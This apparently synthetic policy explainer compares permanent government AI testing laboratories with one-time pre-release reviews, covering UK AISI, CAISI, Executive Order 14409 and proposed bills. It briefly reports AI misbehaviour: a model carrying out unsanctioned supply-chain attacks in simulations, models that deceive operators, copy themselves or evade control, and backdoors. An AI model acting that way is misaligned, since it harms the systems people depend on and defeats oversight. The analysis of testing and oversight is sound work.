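# Permanent government laboratories or one-time reviews for testing frontier AI models

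## What government testing of AI models is and who does it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and offer them for software, research and office work. The same skills can help someone break into a computer network or work out how to make a poison. Since 2023, a few governments have therefore tested these models themselves, sometimes months before their public release.

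Such a test is usually called an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that a developer adds to keep a model from giving harmful help. The two best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI took a new name in 2026, given in full in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its published work uses the name CAISI.

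Developers also test their own models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives two reasons for government testing. It says that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results, and that evaluations touching national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. A private auditor could in principle verify the results but could not easily obtain that knowledge, so only the second reason is specific to government.

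### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluations differ a good deal in detail but follow the same basic procedure. Testers choose a threat, build tasks that stand in for it, get the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, then score and report the results. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the US data company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

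The choice of threat decides most of what follows. The British founding paper listed four areas:

- capabilities that a malicious user could turn to cybercrime or to biological or chemical weapons;
- harms to society, such as manipulation and bias;
- weaknesses in a system's own safeguards and security;
- loss of control, meaning that people might no longer be able to constrain a system that can deceive its operators or copy itself.

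DualChem covers a small part of this ground: "dual-use" chemistry, where the same procedure can yield a useful material or a dangerous one.

For its test tasks, Scale assembled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts curated the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale kept them private because a model that has seen the questions during training can score well without having the skill being tested. Written questions work less well for a threat like hacking, where the concern is what a model can do over many steps. For such threats, testers often use a cyber range, an isolated copy of a computer network where a model can safely attempt an attack.

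The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails when it has one attempt and no tools may succeed with a better prompt, a command line and several hours of computing. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a determined criminal might make more effort than the testers did. The British founding paper named this as a research problem, an "evaluation-capability gap" that opens when evaluators underestimate a system. Safeguards can also hide what a model knows, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

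Scoring is easiest where each question has a right answer. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem and told FedScoop that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. On 600 questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about four percentage points either way (a 95% interval, if the questions are independent), so chance does not explain the gap between the typical and best scores. A cyber test with 20 runs has an interval of about 22 points either way, and long runs use a lot of computing power. Tools like optstop, which the AI Security Institute released as open source, address this by continuing an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stopping it where the estimate is already precise or stable enough.

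The accuracy of models on DualChem was less worrying than the finding that they often recognised a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern. These results come from the company that built the test, however, and what matters for security is uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knew. Correct answers alone do not show how much uplift a model gives, because a novice would still have to do the chemistry.

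AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own, are harder to score. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake along the way. The alternative is to read every step the agent took, which is slow.

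Testers can report their findings to the developer, who may be able to fix any problems, to officials in their own and allied governments, and to the public. The British department said from the start that its institute would not designate any system "safe", and warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or provide assurance that its safeguards work.

### Two designs, and a separate question of power

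Governments can test AI models through pre-release reviews or permanent laboratories. In a pre-release review, the government examines a model once, within a fixed period before its release. A permanent laboratory is a government body that tests models continuously, with its own staff, computers and test environments.

A one-time review ends when the model comes out, while a permanent laboratory can test an early version, the finished model and the model as it stands a year later.

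A review starts when a developer plans to release a model. A laboratory can also start work when somebody finds a new way around a safeguard, or when a foreign company releases a model without seeking approval. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of it. A review that depends on developers coming forward might never have covered that model.

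A one-time review can borrow experts from other agencies or from contractors and send them back afterwards, while a permanent laboratory keeps its staff, the test environments they have built, and the scores earlier models received.

*What can a finding do?* A binding finding can stop or condition a release. An advisory finding only informs those who decide.

The answers to the first three questions don't determine the answer to the last. A government can review a model before release without making the result binding, and it can give a permanent body the power to restrict a model. Every combination has a real or proposed example.

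| | Advisory finding | Binding finding |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time review** | The White House's voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | The review in the proposed American AI Security Act |
| **Permanent body** | UK AI Security Institute | The European Commission's AI Office, under the EU's AI Act |

UK AISI is the clearest example of a permanent testing body without legal power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its staff can report alarming findings to the developer and to ministers, but they cannot decide to hold a model back.

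The White House framework is harder to classify. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that it covers the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. A month later the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so its place in the table is based on other people's descriptions. The AI Office is also an awkward fit because it is a standing regulator with powers to evaluate models, and only loosely a laboratory.

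### From the 2023 summit to tests of unreleased models

The British and American institutes both began in early November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team working on the safety of advanced AI. On 2 November the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee chair in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the taskforce was moving "into a more permanent structure", the AI Safety Institute. Britain thus planned a permanent institute from the start, but one without legal powers. In an early account of its methods, the British institute reported having two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations.

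The United States announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce said the institute would be part of NIST and lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The department also promised standards for testing, and test environments that outside researchers could use.

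On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

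Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 and narrowed their stated aims. On 14 February Peter Kyle, by then the British technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put the new emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". His claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had made bias and other harms to society one of the institute's four priorities. However, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

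On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced his plan to turn the American institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) had a deregulatory tone, and Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But CAISI's listed duties still included testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including any hidden backdoors.

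The 2026 change to CAISSI looks more cosmetic. President Trump had issued an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence", and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA's hurry to comply. NIST's current list of the centre's duties matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements provide for evaluations before a model is publicly available and assessment after deployment, and they support testing in classified environments.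 Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. This is good evidence that developers share models before release even when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the testing, because the count doesn't distinguish quick checks from long investigations, and several evaluations may concern the same model.

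### Mixed bodies, and what people disagree about

Neither institute fits only one design. CAISI has the standing remit of a laboratory and tests models after release, but it also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST also has a separate testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas using data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

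The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", which is what a permanent laboratory is designed to do. Some of the AI Security Institute's work nevertheless resembles a one-time review, because it concerns a single new model. On 28 September 2026, the institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services that the victim relies on.) Three days later, the institute published an update on the security of its own test environments, a kind of maintenance that a body needs if it is going to keep testing new models.

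Governments can have both reviews and a laboratory, and each could make the other easier. Reviews need people who already know how to get the most out of a model, and a laboratory gives those people somewhere to work between releases. A laboratory also needs developers to hand over models early, and the review before a release gives them an occasion to do so. People disagree about what to fund next and which body, if any, should have the legal power to hold a model back. CAISI cannot do everything at once on its budget, which the Associated Press reports is $10 million a year.

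Some of the work may go to private firms instead. On 3 December 2026 the White House said companies in its voluntary AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear if the largest companies both set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms.

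## The case for a review before each release

Supporters of a review before each release argue that a release is hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, but by then attackers may have had weeks to use it. Before release, one company controls the model, and if it waits, it loses some time and revenue.

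Waiting also gives other people time to prepare. In *Kicking the Tires*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that developers increasingly learn what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against them. Their example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. UK AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. A few weeks' warning and some outside help matter most to organisations like small charities and county election offices, which may not have the security staff that a large bank has to respond to such a model. If this argument is right, a review is useful even if nobody blocks the release.

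Supporters also value a fixed review period, because an agency with no deadline can keep asking for one more test. A deadline makes officials reach a view by a known date, which the developer can plan around. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) contrasted a predictable process with the government's sudden suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The suspension followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards.

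Release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model. A government can restrict other models after release if the developer still runs them, as the Fable 5 suspension showed, but it can't undo whatever people did with them in the meantime.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. One short section of the text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with NIST and others:

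1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access.
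4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to electricity companies on 1 June and to everyone on 1 July. The government could have it from 2 May, 60 days before the public. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the developer could release the model to everyone on 2 June.

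No step in this process ends with a pass or a fail. The section's closing clause provides that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials who find something alarming can warn the developer, ask for a delay and start preparing defences. The rest of the order is also about preparing defences. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and it directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order therefore fits the case for giving defenders a head start much better than the case for holding back a dangerous model. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at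 hacking but very good at designing toxins.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the process could miss a risk. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the work.

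An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, gave the government 90 days for the review instead of 30. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this the only major difference between the two texts, and still thought the order prepared the ground for a licensing regime. The same commentator objected to the secrecy, since most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, as Scale AI did with DualChem, but it is much harder to see why the procedure needs to be secret too.

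But the agencies kept the procedure private too. A White House official said in Stanciuc's report that they had completed the framework by the August deadline, but three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only the companies taking part would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy weakens the supporters' own case for the review. A fixed period lets developers who know the rules plan ahead, but new companies, customers and allied governments cannot plan around rules they have not seen.

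### The argument for keeping it voluntary

Ball and Frazier published their proposal on 5 May, four weeks before the order. They wanted developers to give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell CISA, whose director would decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". That is the legal test for using the federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection in public and private organisations.

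The legal test is the step most likely to fail. A new model can make thousands of attacks easier without making any particular attack imminent. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably meet it, because even a couple of dozen attackers could do widespread economic harm with the model. But a cautious director might put more weight on the word "specific" and not use the fund until an attack had begun.

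Ball and Frazier favour a voluntary scheme mainly because the president probably can't impose a mandatory one. Of the three laws they considered, the most plausible basis for a mandate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order that Trump later rescinded. But Ball and Frazier concluded that none of the act's powers neatly fits a demand that a company hand over a model. According to an analysis in Just Security, the courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. Congress could supply that basis. If judges treat a model's software or outputs as protected speech, a mandatory review might still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which would require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. A short deadline would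 help a review meet those requirements.

Ball and Frazier give two reasons why a developer would volunteer for a federal test. No company wants to have skipped one shortly before a wave of attacks, and a short voluntary test may keep Congress from making testing mandatory. The second reason applies only while a mandatory law looks likely, and some supporters of voluntary testing would rather Congress never passed one. The James Madison Institute, which endorsed the Ball and Frazier plan, warned that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power for later administrations.

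The government may already have a choke point for releases without a law. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it started instead with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as licensing in all but name, because the request came two weeks after the government had suspended Fable 5. The 12-day wait is good evidence that a short review is practical, but it does little to show that developers will accept one voluntarily, since OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose access to its own market.

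### The argument for making it mandatory

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Sexton makes the same point by comparing AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the United States checks before they reach the public. The country would not let a drug company leave that process whenever it liked.

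Sexton's better argument is that someone should have to decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release. Two proposals in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would license private auditors to check developers' safety claims. Sexton objects that neither requires anyone, in government or outside it, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model even if the auditors' reports were accurate, a gap that a mandatory review closes.

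Sexton's own design would apply to any company that releases frontier models in the United States. Each launch would require an independent evaluation, defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and as reversible as possible. Either CAISI or licensed auditors could run the evaluation, with help from the intelligence agencies. In both cases, Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. He concedes that government agencies often move more slowly than AI developers, and that a White House could abuse the power to block releases. He also wants evaluation to continue throughout development and after release, so he treats the review as only one necessary part of oversight.

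Gottheimer's American AI Security Act is the most concrete proposal for a mandatory review. He announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that in 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Gottheimer and Lawler instead chose the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks.

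In the review MeriTalk describes, the Commerce Department would first write rules for the models covered. Before releasing one of them, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Substantially modifying the model would restart the process.

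The bill covers more dangers than the executive order and gives the findings legal force. Gottheimer argues that a government agency should do the review because outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a national security review.

The rule on missed deadlines allows a model to be released if the NSA hasn't reached a decision within 60 days. Without this rule, the NSA could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, and developers couldn't rely on a predictable review period. But the deadline "forces a decision" only if the NSA has enough skilled people to reach one in time. If it doesn't, models can be released without a decision, whether they are harmless or dangerous. Models with new and complicated capabilities are the most likely to need more than 60 days, and they are also the ones that most need the review.

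Much also depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that cheap changes after the main training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), can alter what a model can do. A narrow definition would let developers release such changes without review, but under a broad one, a developer that made six substantial modifications a year, one after another, would spend 180 days under review, or 360 if the NSA used every extension.

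### Anthropic's proposal modelled on aviation

Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law, has asked for binding rules and proposed its own version. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models would have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and if they fell short of high safety standards, their release should be "blocked or reversed". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI published eight days before Amodei's essay, in which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

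The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results when they released a materially more capable model, and a wider risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models and the uncensored reports would publish a review of the risk report.

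A government agency would then check whether the developer had published the required documents, whether the evaluator was qualified and disinterested and had enough time and access, and whether either of them had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. Depending on what it found, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent abuse by making the agency go to court for these remedies, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

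Anthropic's framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei's essay suggests. The FAA approves an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but nothing in the framework requires an agency to approve each model before release. The evaluator's published review concerns a report that may be up to six months old, and the ban applies to the developer's next models. Anthropic presents its enforcement measures as options that lawmakers can combine, so Congress could use them to require approval before release.

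A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 sets a higher threshold for intervention. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which follows a report by Politico, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

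In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic said the bill represents its June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The requirement that danger be imminent is a serious obstacle to any review before release. A test can show that a model is able to plan an attack on a power grid, but it usually can't show that someone is about to use the model for one, especially before the public has access to it.

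### How well the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds

The comparison with aircraft and drugs is partly sound. Passengers can't inspect a wing, patients can't test a pill, and people living near a water plant can't judge whether a new model could help someone attack the plant. In each case, the company making the product has a commercial reason to hurry. Requiring approval before release also produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. Drug companies pay for large clinical trials mainly because they can't sell a new drug without them. Developers would probably put more effort into measuring their models' dangers if a release depended on the results.

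The first difficulty is deciding what the test should measure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a stated use, based on trials in which researchers count how many patients improve and how many are harmed. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a published standard. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and the main worry is that someone will deliberately look for a harmful one. Testers have no agreed standard for how much help to a poisoner is too much. UK AISI won't call any system "safe", although that is roughly what a drug or aircraft regulator has to do.

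Time is another problem, because clinical trials and aircraft certification commonly take years, while new frontier models appear every few months. Sexton himself uses the FDA as a warning, citing a sunscreen ingredient that it approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Nobody in this debate proposes a wait that long, but a 30-day review can't produce evidence comparable to a clinical trial's, so it can't justify the same confidence. Supporters of a permanent laboratory add that models keep changing after approval.

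The burden of proof is where the proposals differ most from the systems they are modeled on. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, and if the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may deploy if the review is late. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government must persuade a judge that disaster is close. An earlier stage of drug regulation offers a closer parallel. A company that wants to try a new drug on people for the first time sends its plans to the FDA and may generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. That rule works because the first trial involves few people under close observation, and a much harder test comes later. The equivalent for AI would be a 30-day review before a release to a few trusted partners, followed by a stricter review before general release. The executive order includes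 the first half of this arrangement, but makes it voluntary.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying too much on a review before release. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving parts of the assessment to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the model in March 2019. Certification had missed the fault, and the power to reverse the approval mattered more than the approval itself. Amodei's phrase "blocked or reversed" covers both powers, but a one-time review provides only the power to block.

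Finally, a review before each release would be harder to enforce than aircraft certification, because anyone with suitable computers can download a foreign open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, and an American law can do little to stop its release. Gottheimer's companion bill on Chinese AI, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from federal government devices, but everyone else could still use them.

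## The case for a permanent testing laboratory

A short review needs skilled testers and suitable tests on its first day. Supporters of a permanent laboratory therefore want the government to employ the testers and maintain the tests even when no one is about to release a model.

### What a one-time review would lack

Getting the most out of a model takes practice. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants more money for CAISI, says testers have to experiment with a model's scaffolding (the tools and instructions around it) to find the set-up in which it performs best. They then read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. Testers probably get better at this with each model, and a team that disbands after each review loses most of that benefit.

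Test environments also take time to prepare. At Sandia National Laboratories, the STAISYS project evaluates AI in simulated versions of critical energy infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, preparing energy-system data took about two months until another Sandia project cut the time to a few hours. Two months is twice as long as the whole review under Executive Order 14409. A review team could now use Sandia's faster method, but only because a laboratory spent years developing it.

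The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's plan for federal oversight because it depends on measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions that policymakers would largely have to build. A 30-day review is a poor setting for the research this would require.

The Institute for Progress expects most of the engineering work to come early, because it thinks a good test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, because the best models already answer about two-thirds of DualChem's questions correctly. Once several models answer nearly all of them, the test will no longer show which is strongest. But if tests become outdated quickly, the government has an even greater need for people who can build new ones.

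A permanent body can also lose its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that people have left CAISI and that it has no permanent director. The case for a laboratory therefore depends on keeping experienced staff, which a permanent legal mandate makes easier but doesn't guarantee.

Supporters' main example of what goes wrong without a strong laboratory is the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) adds that the developers alone chose who got early access, and objects that "private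 companies should not get to decide who is prepared".

A review before release might have given officials a few more weeks. Supporters of a permanent laboratory hope for much more time, because testers who measure every new model's hacking skills can see when those skills are approaching a dangerous level. Banks and utilities could then fix old software before a model that dangerous exists.

However, the example doesn't fully support the conclusion. CAISI already existed in the spring of 2026, and its agreement with Anthropic dated from 2024. The Institute for Progress itself writes that the government had more than a year's warning. Either CAISI was too small to turn general warnings into useful ones, as the institute believes, or officials with the power to act weren't listening. More money would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

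A stronger argument for a permanent laboratory is that it can track trends. Suppose it gives next year's best model the same 600 DualChem questions, and the model scores 75%, up from the old model's 67%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so the rise is probably real. But some of it may have come from testers learning to write better prompts. They can check this by giving the old model the new prompts. If its score rises from 67% to 71%, about half of the improvement came from the prompts and half from the new model. This check requires the old questions, the old records and continued access to the old model, and a new review team might have none of them.

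Such comparisons also help with decisions that aren't tied to a particular model's release. The Institute for Progress mentions export controls, which depend partly on how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, and deciding at what level of capability an open-weight model becomes an unacceptable biosecurity risk.

### The working cycle

The laboratory's first job is to keep track of models. The Institute for Progress wants the government to assess all of them regularly, including foreign and open-weight models. Staff can download open-weight models and get access to the rest through agreements with developers. Intelligence agencies can add what they know about foreign projects. Scale AI says the United States should be able to evaluate a new Chinese model within days but can't do so now.

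A laboratory without agreements with companies can study much less. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme for New York State at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to a large public-private computing project. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. The programme has the permanence that supporters want, but its researchers can't warn anyone about an unreleased model.

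The next step is to test each model, but no laboratory can test every one in depth. A sensible approach would be to give each model a short set of core tests and save longer tests for models that do well on them. The Institute for Progress describes core tests for help with weapons, for cyber vulnerabilities, and for backdoors and Chinese state propaganda in foreign models. Even the smaller version of CAISI it describes could run these, while a better-funded one could run a wider set more often.

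A permanent laboratory tests a model again when something important changes, such as when the developer connects it to new tools or an outsider finds a way around its safeguards. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow for this. If testers have kept the original set-up, they can repeat only the tests that the change could affect. They can also check whether a developer's repair worked, which a one-time review can't do if the repair comes after the review ends.

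Whoever can fix a weakness then needs to know about it. The developer can fix a hole in a model's safeguards. But if a model can exploit a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, the software's maker and the water companies need to know, and the model's developer can do little to help except delay the release. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to help set up an information-sharing centre for this purpose. Banks, utilities and other operators would report attacks that used AI, and the centre would alert the others so that they could patch their systems.

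There is some evidence that this step works in Britain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies didn't credit to it, but on the public record, UK AISI is better at finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to developers.

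Finally, the laboratory revises its tests. It needs to replace questions that leak, for the same reason that Scale kept DualChem's questions private, and add tasks when operators report an attack that the existing tests missed. If it replaces everything at once, it can no longer compare new models with old ones, unless it gives a few models both the old and the new test and uses their scores to connect the two.

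### Four proposals

The main American proposals all treat CAISI's current capacity as inadequate. They differ over whether the government should do the testing itself, contract with a nonprofit laboratory or buy tests from companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI into CAISI+, which would remain inside NIST. One part would test models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception or seeking power. Another would respond to emergencies, and a third would research how to make AI reliable and controllable. The proposal also includes secure computers, which take so long to build that planning would have to begin immediately.

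Its most unusual feature is the director's access to the president. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. This would be remarkable authority for the head of a centre in a measurement agency, but it addresses the failure that worried people about Mythos, because a test result is not much use as a warning if it takes three weeks to reach someone who can act on it.

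The Federation suggests authorising CAISI+ for five years at first, with a Government Accountability Office audit after three years and a National Academies study of its technical work. Core functions would become permanent later. This is a reasonable compromise, since a laboratory that produces poor tests shouldn't be guaranteed permanent funding, although five years may seem short to a researcher choosing between a government job and a private one.

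The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a different legal form. The National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, which is a private or university-managed organisation that works for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. NASA sets the broad goals, and the laboratory works out how to meet them, including how to land a rover on Mars.

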